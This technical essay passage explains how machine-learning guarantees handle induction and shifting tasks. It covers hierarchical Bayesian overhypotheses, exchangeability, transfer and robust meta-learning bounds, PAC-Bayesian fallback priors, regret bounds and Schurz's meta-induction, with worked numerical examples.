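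Kemp and colleagues use a less crude model, in which β is the average share of black marbles across the stack and α measures how mixed the individual bags are. After one black marble, the probability that a second from the same bag is black is (αβ + 1)/(α + 1), which is close to 1 when α is small and close to β when α is large. At the top level they assume only a mild expectation that α is small, set by a single number λ, and they report that changing λ makes little qualitative difference. After ten all-white and ten all-black bags, the model infers that α is small and β is about a half, so one black marble from a new bag makes it nearly certain that the whole bag is black. A conventional model with α fixed at 1 and β at 1/2 gives a 75% chance that the next marble is black, however many earlier bags were observed.

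The same model can learn that one example is weak evidence. Kemp and colleagues gave it 20 imaginary tribes with obesity rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Matching the average and spread of those rates gives β = 0.25 and α of about 14, so meeting one obese member of a new tribe raises the estimate for that tribe only from 25% to 30%. People reason in a similar way. In the experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues that inspired the example, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but gave a much lower figure for obesity.

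### How general the top level can be

Kemp and colleagues acknowledge a possible regress, since something has to constrain the learning of constraints. They would add levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. Henderson, Noah Goodman and colleagues (2010) apply the idea to science in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*. A scientist who fits a straight line to some measurements assumes that the relation is linear. In a hierarchical model, the level above contains polynomials of every degree, and the level above that offers a choice between polynomials and sums of waves. The scientist then has to assume only that the relation is of one of these broad kinds, and can use the data to judge the rest. Henderson and colleagues conclude that in many cases the assumptions at the top will be weaker than those of a single-level model. The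 modeller must still choose the range of options at the top and the probabilities that connect each level to the one below.

The table of marbles understates how much those fixed parts assume. Its only options are U and M, with no row for a stack in which nine bags in ten have a single colour, which is why 15 bags produce near-certainty. Suppose instead that the share of single-coloured bags could be anything, that every share is equally plausible beforehand, and that someone empties each bag. After n single-coloured bags, the probability that the next has one colour is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten. A sceptic whose prior is equivalent to having already seen one single-coloured bag and 99 mixed ones would be at 10% after ten bags. That prior still fades, but a hundred times more slowly, and the sceptic would need about 1,000 bags to reach 91%.

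If one assumes only that bags are IID, up to 26% of them could still be mixed even when all ten bags sampled are single-coloured, the same weak limit as for the ten environments earlier. The much stronger conclusion from U and M depends on the assumption that all the bags in a stack are alike.

### A bag from another factory

Evidence reduces a prior's influence only between hypotheses that assign that evidence different probabilities. Goodman's new riddle of induction depends on this. A stone is grue if someone examined it before a certain date and found it green, or if nobody examined it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date has been both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but they make different predictions about every other emerald. The same problem arises with bags. Let V be the overhypothesis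 that the bags opened so far have one colour each and all later bags are mixed. U and V are the counterparts of worlds A and B, and no bag opened so far can shift the odds between them. A learner who started out holding U ten times as probable as V can never be more than 10/11, or 91%, sure that the next bag has a single colour.

A fair reply is that V is one of many hypotheses of the same type, each putting the change at a different bag, and every single-coloured bag refutes one of them. The hypotheses' weights can't add up to more than 1, so if U began with any weight at all, the probability that the change comes at the next bag must eventually shrink towards zero. A careful learner can therefore grow confident about the next bag without ruling out a change. But this works only as long as nothing marks the next bag as a likely place for the change.

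A label from another factory is such a mark. Suppose the 15 earlier bags all came from one factory and the new bag comes from a second, which sells half-and-half mixtures. After one black marble from the new bag, the learner that gave U a prior probability of one in a million gives a 99.95% probability to a second black one. The true probability is 50%, which this learner would have given before it saw any bags. If the second marble is white, U is refuted, and the learner then expects mixed bags from the first factory too, because its model cannot represent two factories.

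Adding a level fixes that. Kemp and colleagues extend their model to sort categories into kinds, such as objects and substances, each with its own overhypothesis, and to introduce a new kind when the data support one. Suppose that each factory makes either single-coloured or mixed bags of marbles, and that the share of factories making single-coloured bags is equally likely to take any value. Learning that one factory makes single-coloured bags then raises the probability that the second does too from 1/2 to 2/3. After one black marble from the second factory, the probability of another is 5/6, or 83%. This is much more sensible than 99.95%, but a million further bags from the first factory would not change it, because they are all evidence about one factory.

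### Exchangeability

Some of the discomfort with the task-IID assumption is about the environment, because it is hard to believe that a fixed probability distribution generates diagnostic questions or programming jobs. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s how to replace this assumption with a judgement that the sequence is exchangeable, meaning that reordering it never changes its probability. For example, black, black, white is exactly as probable as white, black, black. People can make this judgement without a view about mechanisms, as long as they have no reason to treat any position in the sequence as special.

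Exchangeability is strictly weaker than IID, because every IID sequence is exchangeable but some exchangeable sequences aren't IID. The bags are one such sequence for a learner unsure between U and M. Their order doesn't matter, but they aren't independent, since one single-coloured bag makes the next more likely to be single-coloured.

De Finetti's theorem shows how much weaker. If an endless sequence of 0s and 1s is exchangeable, there is a weighting μ of the numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that the probability of any particular opening stretch of n digits with k ones is

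∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s has the same probabilities as one produced by choosing θ at random from a distribution μ and then repeatedly tossing a coin that gives 1 with probability θ. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to much more general objects, including tasks. Anyone who judges an infinite sequence of tasks to be exchangeable is therefore committed to treating them as IID draws from some unknown environment Q. Baxter's theorem holds for every Q, so it holds here too. The bound is no better than before, but relying on it no longer requires believing that Q is a physical fact.

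For a finite number of tasks, exchangeability is slightly weaker still. If two marbles of different colours are drawn in random order, both orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But two flips of a coin with a random bias can't reproduce them, because the flips would sometimes match. Exchangeability still gives useful guarantees. Suppose a developer tests a finished system on 99 tasks and judges these and the next task to be exchangeable. By symmetry, there is at most a 1% chance that the system does strictly worse on the next task than on every one of the 99. This short argument requires neither an environment nor a measure of capacity.

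Exchangeability also fails if someone picks the new task because it looks unlike the earlier ones, since whether items are exchangeable depends on what is known about them. If nobody knows which factory made which bag, and the order is random, bags from two factories are exchangeable. If the new bag carries a label that no earlier bag had, swapping it with an earlier one changes the probability of the sequence. De Finetti allowed for partial exchangeability, in which items are interchangeable within a group but not between groups. A task that a user already recognises as off-support is in a group of its own, so applying conclusions from the training tasks to it requires a judgement about how the groups are related.

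### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Giraud-Carrier and Provost shouldn't have tried to supply a general assumption about the world. In their view, the sceptic is the one who assumes that all learning situations are equally probable, and so should defend that assumption. (The philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls people who assume this strongly biased, because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.) Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that using a learning algorithm doesn't commit anyone to a claim about learning problems in general. Here they follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume made a logical error. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that there is one assumption that every induction needs, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is everyone's mother. For example, a tide forecast relies on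 facts about the moon, while a spam filter relies on facts about mail.

They apply this to algorithms by asking what an algorithm takes as input. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as a function from data to conclusions, and such a function must contain its own bias. Many standard methods take both data and a model, meaning the set of hypotheses to consider. The user supplies the bias through the model, and the method can be judged by what it does with whatever model it is given.

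Empirical risk minimisation, the simplest case, picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error. If it chooses from a set F of |F| hypotheses using n IID examples, the expected true error of its choice exceeds that of the best hypothesis in F by at most √(ln|F|/2n), which is about 0.06 for 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 examples. The opposite method, which picks the hypothesis with the highest training error, comes equally close to the worst hypothesis in F. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it absurd to call these two methods equally justified, and they defend cross-validation on the same grounds. A simple version of cross-validation trains m candidate learners on half the data and compares them on the other half, and its expected error is within √(ln m/n) of the best candidate's. This guarantee is only relative to the best candidate on the list, so it doesn't contradict Giraud-Carrier, who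 was asking for a learner that suits the world's actual distribution of functions.

Two learners can therefore both be justified and still disagree. One user may supply the 361 straight-line rules from the earlier example and another the 361 cubics, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either set. On this view, Baxter's meta-learner is one more method with two inputs, the second of which is a family of hypothesis spaces.

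Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim to have answered Hume. The guarantees assume IID examples and extend only slightly beyond that case. The model still needs a justification, so the regress remains, though it soon moves outside machine learning and becomes the ordinary problem of induction. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds such a regress less worrying than Hume's circle, because each step is a specific claim that one can investigate, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter. They also note that in deep neural networks the method is hard to separate from the model, so a user can't point to a well-defined set of hypotheses and defend it.

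### Who vouches for the model

This matters most for an off-support task. In world B of the ten-bit example, the meta-learner has selected the 2,048 rules that depend only on the number of ones, and is then given the first-bit question. With 1,000 examples of that question, empirical risk minimisation will come within about six percentage points of the best rule in the set, as the theorem guarantees, but even that best rule is wrong 38% of the time. The method is still justified relative to its model, but the old tasks give no reason to trust the model here, because they were a different kind of task.

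A reason to prefer a different set of rules can come from knowledge of the new task or from the task's own examples. An engineer who knows that the first bit is a fault signal can supply a suitable set of rules. This is a sound local justification, but it does not come from the meta-learning. To use the examples instead, a developer could keep a second model in reserve, containing the 20 rules that copy or reverse a single bit, and let cross-validation choose. With 1,000 examples, the expected error is at most 2.6 points above that of the better candidate, which here is close to zero. Keeping more models in reserve adds little to this margin, which grows only with the logarithm of their number. For a million models, it is 12 points with 1,000 examples and under 4 points with 10,000. A developer who can get that many examples has little need to know in advance which kind of task is coming,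 provided that a suitable model is on the list.

But people turn to meta-learning when examples of the new task are scarce. With ten examples, the margin for a million models is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is pessimistic, but a direct count gives a similar result. If a million unsuitable models give yes/no answers no better than coin tosses, about 1,000 of them will match all ten labels by luck. To choose the right model over those, the learner has to rank them by a preference it already had, either learnt from the old tasks or built in by its designer.

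## Guarantees that allow for a change of tasks

Baxter's Theorem 2 relies on the task-IID assumption, so it no longer applies if even one in a hundred of a hospital's diagnostic questions changes, although a system that worked well before will almost certainly continue to work. One way to allow for such changes is to let future tasks come from a different environment and add a term to the bound for the difference. Another is to bound the error in the worst environment of a stated set. A third is to wait for examples of the new task and base the guarantee on those.

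### The price of a shift

Let Q be the environment that produced the training tasks and Q′ the one that future tasks come from. The total variation distance between them, TV(Q, Q′), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of tasks. If Q gives medical tasks a probability of 0.1 and Q′ gives them 0.4, the distance is at least 0.3. It is 0 if the environments are identical and 1 if they have no tasks in common. For any hypothesis space H,

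er_Q′(H) ≤ er_Q(H) + TV(Q, Q′).

The proof uses the fact that the lowest error H allows on a random task is between 0 and 1. The average error is therefore the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the error exceeds t. The tasks on which the error exceeds t form a set, so for every t this probability differs between Q and Q′ by at most TV(Q, Q′). The interval has length 1, so the average errors also differ by at most TV(Q, Q′).

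If the error under Q is 0.05 and the distance is 0.3, the error under Q′ is at most 0.35. These two numbers alone can't give a better limit, because 0.3 of the probability may have moved from tasks that H handles perfectly to tasks that it always gets wrong. At a distance of 1 the limit is 1.05, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

The inequality is most useful for working out how much the tasks can change before the error becomes unacceptable. A developer who measured an error of 5% and can tolerate 20% needs to assume only that no more than 0.15 of the probability moves, not that future tasks will come from Q. A hospital that knows how its admissions have varied from year to year might be able to defend that assumption, even though nobody could defend assuming no change.

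Total variation has a serious weakness, which is that it counts any two different tasks as completely different. Suppose that every training task is to predict a sine curve of height 1 and every future task is to predict one of height 1.01. The distance is 1 and the bound is empty. The Wasserstein distance avoids this. It starts from some measure of how far apart two tasks are, and it equals the average distance over which one has to move the probability in Q to turn it into Q′, by the cheapest plan. For the sine curves it is 0.01. If moving a task by one unit changes the lowest error in H by at most L, then pairing each future task with the old task it was moved from gives

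er_Q′(H) ≤ er_Q(H) + L × W(Q, Q′),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. This bound can cover off-support tasks, provided that they lie close to old ones. But L now has to hold for tasks that nobody has seen. There is one measure of distance for which it always does, if the inputs stay the same: the share of inputs on which two tasks have different answers. A rule that is wrong on 5% of inputs for one task is wrong on at most 15% for another task that differs from it on 10%, so L is 1. That distance, however, depends on the answers to the new task.

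*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studies a single learning problem whose data change. For the standard method of minimising training error, it derives an error bound that grows in proportion to the size of the shift. A matching example proves that this dependence can't be improved for that method, although methods designed to withstand shifts have bounds with better terms.

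### Training tasks from two environments

A developer often has many tasks from one environment and a few from the environment where the system will be used. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) calls these the source and target environments. Its example is a health application that is trained on one population of users and then serves another with different health profiles. The learner receives N data sets of M examples each. A share β of the data sets comes from source tasks and the rest from target tasks, and each is identified as one or the other. The learner uses them to choose the settings of a training procedure, such as its starting point, by minimising a weighted average of training losses, with weight α on the source tasks and 1 − α on the target tasks.

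Their Theorem 3.1 limits the average gap between this training loss and the loss on a new target task. For losses between 0 and 1, and if every task from the same environment has the same influence on the learner, it reads

average gap ≤ α·√((D + I_s)/2) + (1 − α)·√(I_t/2) + a term for the limited data of the new task.

I_s and I_t are mutual informations that measure how much can be learned from the chosen settings about the data of any one source task or target task. They should shrink towards zero as the number of tasks grows. The last term shrinks as M grows. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the source to the target. It is the average, over data sets from the source, of the logarithm of a data set's probability under the source environment divided by its probability under the target environment.

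Jose and colleagues point out that D doesn't shrink as tasks and examples accumulate, so even with unlimited data the gap is only known to be at most α·√(D/2). This resembles the simple bound above, because the total variation distance is at most √(D/2) by Pinsker's inequality. If D is 0.18, this term is 0.3 when the learner puts all its weight on source tasks and 0.15 when it puts half there. Setting α to zero removes the term but leaves the learner with only target tasks, and if there are just 20 of those, I_t may be large. A larger share of target tasks therefore helps indirectly, by letting the learner use a small α without making I_t too large. When there are no target tasks in training, the bound still holds with α = 1, and the term is the full √(D/2).

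A companion bound holds with high probability over the training data. It replaces D with a sum over the source tasks used in training, in which each task T contributes ln(P(T)/P′(T)), where P(T) and P′(T) are its probabilities under the source and target environments. If every task counts equally, so that α = β, and the other terms vanish as the data grows, the remaining term is √(βD/2), where D now compares the two distributions over tasks.

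Both bounds require that anything that can occur in the source environment can also occur in the target, but the target may contain things that never occur in the source. For example, the bounds still apply if 70% of future tasks come from the old environment and 30% are of a kind that had probability zero in training. In that case D is at most ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, and √(D/2) is 0.42. The total variation bound gives 0.30 for the same change, so the KL version is looser here. The KL version becomes vacuous when new kinds make up more than about 86% of future tasks.

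In the reverse case, the only change is that a kind of task with probability 0.01 in training never occurs again. The bound divides by zero for that kind, so D is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. But the total variation distance is only 0.01, so the average error can rise by at most 0.01. The developer can make the theorem apply by deleting the obsolete tasks before training. If the two environments have nothing in common, neither approach gives a guarantee.

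### Where the number comes from

These bounds are all correct, but each contains a quantity that compares the old environment with the new. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions are generally unknown. Their algorithm chooses settings by minimising the high-probability bound, which it can do without knowing the shift term because that term doesn't depend on the settings. In their experiments, this could outperform plain minimisation of the training loss when tasks and examples were few. But a developer who wants to state the guarantee as a number still needs a value for the shift term.

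Target tasks could be used to estimate the distance between the training and target environments, but a developer with enough of them hardly needs the estimate. With 600 tasks drawn independently from the target environment, Hoeffding's inequality limits a finished system's average error to within 0.05 of the observed average, without any comparison of environments. Estimating the distance between two distributions over tasks would usually take more data than that. Bounds that allow for a change of tasks are more useful when there are perhaps 20 target tasks, which are worth using but too few to rely on alone (the margin would be 0.27).

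*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives a bound for in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. For changed conditions, the bound adds a Wasserstein term for the shift in inputs. One could estimate this shift from unlabelled inputs alone, which are easier to obtain than labelled data. But the proof keeps the distribution of tasks the same, so the bound doesn't account for a change of tasks.

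Knowledge of the application can help too, especially if the bound splits the penalty for a change of tasks into parts. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a task consists of a starting situation, rules for how the situation changes after each action, and a reward. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound with a separate divergence for each. An engineer who is moving a warehouse robot to new goals on the same floor can set the first two divergences to zero and consider only the one for the reward.

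If there are no target tasks and no such knowledge, the developer can't estimate the distance between the old environment and the source of the next task from the training data. In worlds A and B of the ten-bit example, the training tasks have the same distribution, but this distance is 0 in A and 1 in B. The developer now has to assume how much the tasks change, rather than whether they change. An amount is easier to discuss and to get approximately right, but it still comes from outside the data.

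### Preparing for the worst case

A developer can list the kinds of task that might come up and train for the worst of them, without putting a number on the shift. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, apply this to MAML, a widely used method from 2017 that looks for initial network weights from which a single training step on a few examples gives a low loss. MAML minimises the average loss over all the training tasks. The paper's variant, TR-MAML, groups the tasks into kinds, for example all tasks that involve characters from one alphabet, and minimises the average loss on the kind where that average is highest.

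Suppose three kinds of task make up 60%, 39% and 1% of training, and an ordinary system has errors of 2%, 4% and 30% on them. Its average error is 3.1%, but this rises to 30% if all tasks are of the third kind. A system trained for the worst case might have errors of 8%, 9% and 10%. Its average error under the training proportions is higher, at 8.4%, but it can't exceed 10% under any proportions, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest member. Minimising the loss on the worst kind is therefore the same as minimising the worst loss over all possible proportions. This also deals with rare tasks, which have little weight in an average over Q, as long as they appear in training and are labelled as a separate kind.

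Theorem 4 in the paper extends this to new kinds of task that are mixtures of the old ones. The loss on such a mixture is at most the worst training loss plus a margin for limited data. Collins and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, each task was to predict a sine curve from 5 or 10 points. They divided the curves' possible heights, from 0.1 to 5, into 490 narrow bands, trained on the 95 lowest and the 5 highest, and tested on all 490. In the second, each task was to distinguish handwritten characters from a single alphabet after seeing one or five samples of each. They trained on 25 alphabets and tested on 20 others.

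| Test | Average, MAML | Average, TR-MAML | Worst kind, MAML | Worst kind, TR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curves, 5 points (squared error) | 1.02 | 1.09 | 3.89 | 2.82 |
| Sine curves, 10 points (squared error) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 1.68 |
| 5 characters, 1 sample each (accuracy) | 93.5% | 93.1% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| 20 characters, 1 sample each (accuracy) | 67.6% | 74.3% | 49.7% | 58.4% |
| 20 characters, 5 samples each (accuracy) | 80.0% | 87.6% | 67.9% | 78.2% |

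Performance on the worst kind of task improved in every test, usually with little or no loss in average performance. Theorem 4 doesn't explain this. A mixture of low curves and high curves contains no curve of height 3, so the theorem doesn't cover 390 of the 490 bands. It doesn't cover the 20 new alphabets either. Sampling alone may account for some of the large gains with 20 characters. MAML sampled each alphabet in proportion to the number of different problems that can be built from it, whereas TR-MAML sampled all alphabets equally. With 20 characters per problem, an alphabet of 40 characters gives 2.6 million times as many problems as an alphabet of 25.

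Other results define the set of possible test distributions by their distance from the training distribution. Ma and Wang (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that trains on tasks of several difficulty levels. They prove that it adapts to the difficulty of a new task from the examples in its input. They also prove that its error falls at the best possible rate, even compared with methods that know the test distribution, for every test distribution within a certain chi-squared divergence of the training distribution for that difficulty. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared amount by which the ratio of the two probabilities differs from 1. If it is at most 1, a kind of task that made up 1% of training can make up at most 11% of the test, and a kind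 with probability zero in training must stay at zero, so the set excludes off-support tasks.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, measure the change of tasks with a Wasserstein distance, so their guarantee can cover tasks that had zero probability in training. Each task is a linear relation with d coefficients, and the learner is a single-layer linear version of a Transformer that sees N examples. For every task distribution within a distance ρ of a central one, the error is at most the error at the centre plus two main terms, one proportional to ρ·√(d/m) and the other to ρ²/√N, where m measures the size of the network. They conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows with the square root of m. In synthetic tests with m from 4 to 1,024, it grew as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. They describe results from 21 real language models as qualitative support.

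There is reason to be careful about the title's conclusion. One of the paper's lemmas equates the trained model with ridge regression, a standard formula that doesn't include m. The bound depends on m only through a separate limit on how much the predictions can change when the task changes. The analysis also covers only linear relations.

Each of these results assumes that the new environment belongs to a chosen set of possibilities. This is weaker than the task-IID assumption because the set includes the old environment and many others, but it leads to worse performance on familiar tasks. Someone also has to choose the kinds of task, or the centre and radius of the set, before the next task arrives. In world B, the set of all mixtures of the old tasks contains only questions about the number of ones. A developer could add "is the first bit a one?" with little loss of performance, but would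 have to think of that question in advance.

The set also has to leave some tasks out to be useful. If it contains every yes/no question about the 1,024 strings, then, as with Belot's sequences, the correct answers to one of them will be the opposite of the learner's on every string it hasn't seen. The worst-case error on unseen strings is therefore 100% for every learner.

### Examples of the new task

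Some guarantees don't depend on the source of the task at all. Baxter's Theorem 3 concerns a learner that has already settled on a hypothesis space H and now receives m examples of a new task. If

m ≥ max{ (64/ε²) · log(4C/δ), 16/ε² },

where C is the capacity of H, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H has a true error of at most its training error plus ε. The task may be any probability distribution whatever, and the environment Q doesn't appear. The theorem only needs H to be fixed before the examples arrive. A learner that chose H by studying other tasks satisfies this, whether or not those tasks resembled the new one.

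A bound can therefore still apply to a novel task. For such a task, the theorem guarantees that the training error is a reliable measure of the true error, given enough examples. In world B, where even the best rule in the meta-learner's H is wrong 38% of the time, the training error will be close to 38% with enough examples. The theorem's constants are very loose. For ε and δ of 0.05, it requires about 307,000 examples for a problem with 1,024 possible inputs. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the 2,048 rules in H and adding up the chances of failure reduces the requirement to about 2,100.

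An accurate measurement is more useful if the learner has a fallback for when the result is bad. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) describes the problem for optimisers, which are algorithms for finding the input that minimises a function. In experiments by another group, several learned methods failed on test functions unlike those in their training, while classical algorithms continued to work. A system that had learnt to pick an optimiser on BBOB, a standard collection of test functions, also failed to transfer to a second collection, Nevergrad, and its developers blamed the low similarity between the two. These failures are a further reason to keep a fallback, as in the cross-validation example, and PAC-Bayesian bounds give another way to calculate the penalty for doing so.

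In these bounds the learner begins with a prior π over the predictors. After M examples it shifts the weight to a new distribution ν, called the posterior, and makes its predictions by picking predictors at random according to ν. Rezazadeh gives the classic version, due to David McAllester in 1999. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true error under ν exceeds the average training error by at most

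√( (D(ν‖π) + ln(M/δ)) / (2(M − 1)) ).

D(ν‖π) is the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior. If the learner ends up with a single predictor, it is the negative logarithm of that predictor's prior weight, so the bound is looser for predictors with less prior weight. Like Theorem 3, the bound holds for any task and any prior, provided that the prior was fixed before the M examples arrived.

Now let the prior be a mixture, with weight 0.99 on a prior learnt from old tasks and 0.01 on a fallback. The mixture gives every predictor at least a hundredth of the weight that the fallback alone would give it. The ratio inside the logarithm therefore grows by a factor of at most 100, and

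D(ν‖mixture) ≤ D(ν‖fallback) + ln 100,

which adds at most 4.6. Measured against the learnt prior, the increase is at most ln(1/0.99), or 0.01.

For the first-bit question, the learnt prior spreads its weight equally over the 2,048 rules that count ones, and the fallback over the 20 rules that copy or reverse one bit. The table gives the upper limit on the true error at 95% confidence, assuming that the best counting rule is wrong on 38% of the examples and the correct one-bit rule on none.

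| Labelled examples | Learnt prior only | Mixture, 0.01 on the fallback | Fallback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 60% | 49% |
| 100 | 65% | 28% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 41% | 3.1% | 2.8% |

With 1,000 examples, giving the fallback a weight of only 0.01 raises the limit by 1.4 percentage points compared with giving it all the weight. Even a weight of one in a million would give a limit of 11.6%. On a task from the old environment, the mixture raises the limit by less than a hundredth of a point. Developers have little reason to leave the fallback out, but it has to contain a rule that works. A predictor with no prior weight in either part still has an infinite penalty.

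A developer who isn't going to adapt the system any further can test it without using the theory of priors. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln 20/(2 × 0.05²), or about 600, labelled examples that nobody used to build or tune the system. If the system makes no mistakes, 59 examples are enough to show with the same confidence that its error is below 5%. These sample sizes don't depend on how the system was trained or how unusual the task is. The firm with the Lisbon office could have labelled 600 messages from the new office and found out that its filter was discarding orders.

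That check requires 600 labels for each task. A developer who cares only about the average over many new tasks can use far fewer labels by drawing 600 tasks at random from the new environment and testing the system on one example of each. However, the result then applies to later tasks only if they come from that environment too, which is the task-IID assumption again.

All these guarantees need labels, which are sometimes unavailable. For example, an engineer testing a system that predicts whether a new alloy will last thirty years in seawater would have to wait thirty years for the labels or rely on a faster test that might be misleading.

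They also give no limit before the examples arrive, and at 20 examples the best limit in the table is 49%, hardly better than tossing a coin. During the first few hundred decisions, the user relies on the learnt bias and whatever reasons there are to think it suits the task. If a task comes only once and allows no trial, the user never gets the examples these guarantees need.

Finally, the task must stay the same, with its examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases that follow. The assumption that caused trouble between tasks is therefore still present within each one. If the firm labels 600 messages in March and the spammers change their methods in April, the March result is not guaranteed to hold in April. Regret bounds, which compare a learner's total loss with that of the best competitor in a stated set, don't require this assumption.

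## Guarantees that assume no task distribution

A learner's regret is its total loss minus the loss of the best competitor in a stated set. The learner and its competitors face the same tasks, so a limit on regret can hold for every possible sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary picks. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this ends the regress. The guarantees in Baxter's theorem and at every level above it depend on future cases coming from the same source as past ones, which the learner's data can't establish. A limit on regret depends instead on which competitors are in the set, and the person who chose the set knows which ones they are.

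### Competing with a list of rivals

Suppose that each task is one yes/no question, and that a rule learnt from earlier tasks suggests an answer. One rival, the follower, always gives the suggested answer a probability of 0.9. Another, the doubter, gives it 0.1. Their loss on a question is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability they gave to the answer that proved right. This is the log loss, measured in bits. It is 0.15 for p = 0.9, 1 for p = 0.5 and 3.3 for p = 0.1. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total loss of a predictor ν on a sequence of answers x is

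L(ν, x) = log₂(1/ν(x)),

where ν(x) is the product of the probabilities that ν gave to the answers in x.

A mixture gives each rival i a starting weight w_i, with weights that add up to at most 1, and predicts the weighted average of the rivals' probabilities. After each answer it updates the weights as the Bayesian learner did with Goodman's bags. The probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence works out as

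ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w_i·ν_i(x) for every rival i. Taking logarithms gives

L(ξ, x) − L(ν_i, x) ≤ log₂(1/w_i).

With two rivals of equal weight, the regret is at most 1 bit for any number of questions. The table gives total losses in bits over 20 questions.

| Suggested answer is right on | Follower | Doubter | Mixture of the two | Always says 50% |
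|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 20 questions | 3.0 | 66.4 | 4.0 | 20 |
| none | 66.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 10 of the 20 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 20 |

In the last row the mixture has no regret, but it does much worse than a predictor that always predicts 50%. Adding that predictor to the list, with equal weight on all three rivals, reduces the mixture's loss in that row to 21.6 and raises the limit on regret from 1 bit to 1.6. The limit grows slowly with the length of the list, and is only 10 bits for a thousand equally weighted rivals. Regret relative to a rival with a weight of 0.01 is at most 6.6 bits, the same penalty as for the fallback prior (ln 100, in different units).

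On most tasks the loss is something other than log loss, such as the share of cases that a learner gets wrong. A standard method then picks one of K learners at random before each task, with a probability proportional to e^(−η × the learner's total loss so far). Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi gave the usual bound in a textbook of 2006, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected regret over T tasks is at most √((T/2)·ln K), or per task

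√(ln K / 2T).

For K = T = 1,000, the bound is 0.059. Setting η = 0.24 gives this bound, so a learner whose total loss is 10 higher than the leader's is about a tenth as likely to be picked.

This is the same formula as for empirical risk minimisation, with learners and tasks in place of the 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 examples. It now limits the average over the 1,000 tasks that arrived, whatever they were, rather than the expected error on a new case from the same distribution.

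The list can also contain strategies, such as switching from one learner to another. Suppose that world B has 1,000 tasks, of which the first 500 are questions about the number of ones and the last 500 ask for a single bit. A learner that knows only counting rules errs on 38% of cases in the second half, or 19% overall, and a one-bit learner errs on 40% of cases in the first half, or 20% overall. A method that chooses between them has a guarantee of about 21%, which is 19% plus a margin of 1.9 points. Adding every strategy that switches once from one learner to the other brings the number of rivals to 2,000 and the margin to 6.2 points. But one rival now makes hardly any errors, so the guarantee improves to about 6%. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) applies this method generally, treating each complicated strategy as another rival with its own prior weight.

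The guarantee is useful only if at least one of the learners performs well. If the best of the thousand learners errs on 60% of cases, the bound is 66%. The method also needs feedback on every learner after every task, including the learners it didn't pick. A hospital would have to run all thousand systems on each diagnostic question and later find out which were right. If it sees only the score of the system it used, the guarantee is much weaker. With K systems and T tasks, the bound on extra errors relative to the best system then grows at least in proportion to √(KT), which for K = T = 1,000 is as large as the number of tasks.

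For anyone facing a task without precedent, the bound's most serious gap is that it limits only total regret. An average regret of 0.059 over 1,000 tasks is a total of 59, so the learner could fail completely on 59 tasks in a row on which some rival made no mistakes and still satisfy the bound. In world B, the first single-bit question could easily be one of those tasks.

### Meta-induction as an answer to Hume

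Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, has used bounds of this kind to answer Hume's problem of induction. He builds on Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed and tried to show instead that it will succeed if any method does. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Reichenbach's own version was not convincing. Schurz's version, meta-induction, weights the predictions of all the methods the predictor has access to, from scientific models to fortune-tellers, by their past success. Over a long enough sequence, its success rate comes to match that of the best accessible method, however irregular nature is. Inductive methods have so far predicted better than the alternatives, so meta-induction currently favours them, and a reason to follow meta-induction is therefore also a reason to rely on induction.

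This seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all methods have the same expected success. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2016) tries to dissolve the conflict, and a later paper gives the main reason. If all sequences are equally probable, the infinite sequences on which meta-induction does better than an inferior method have a total probability of zero, so they don't affect the average even though there are uncountably many of them. Schurz argues that these are the only sequences on which an intelligent method has any chance, so it makes no sense to rule them out from the start.

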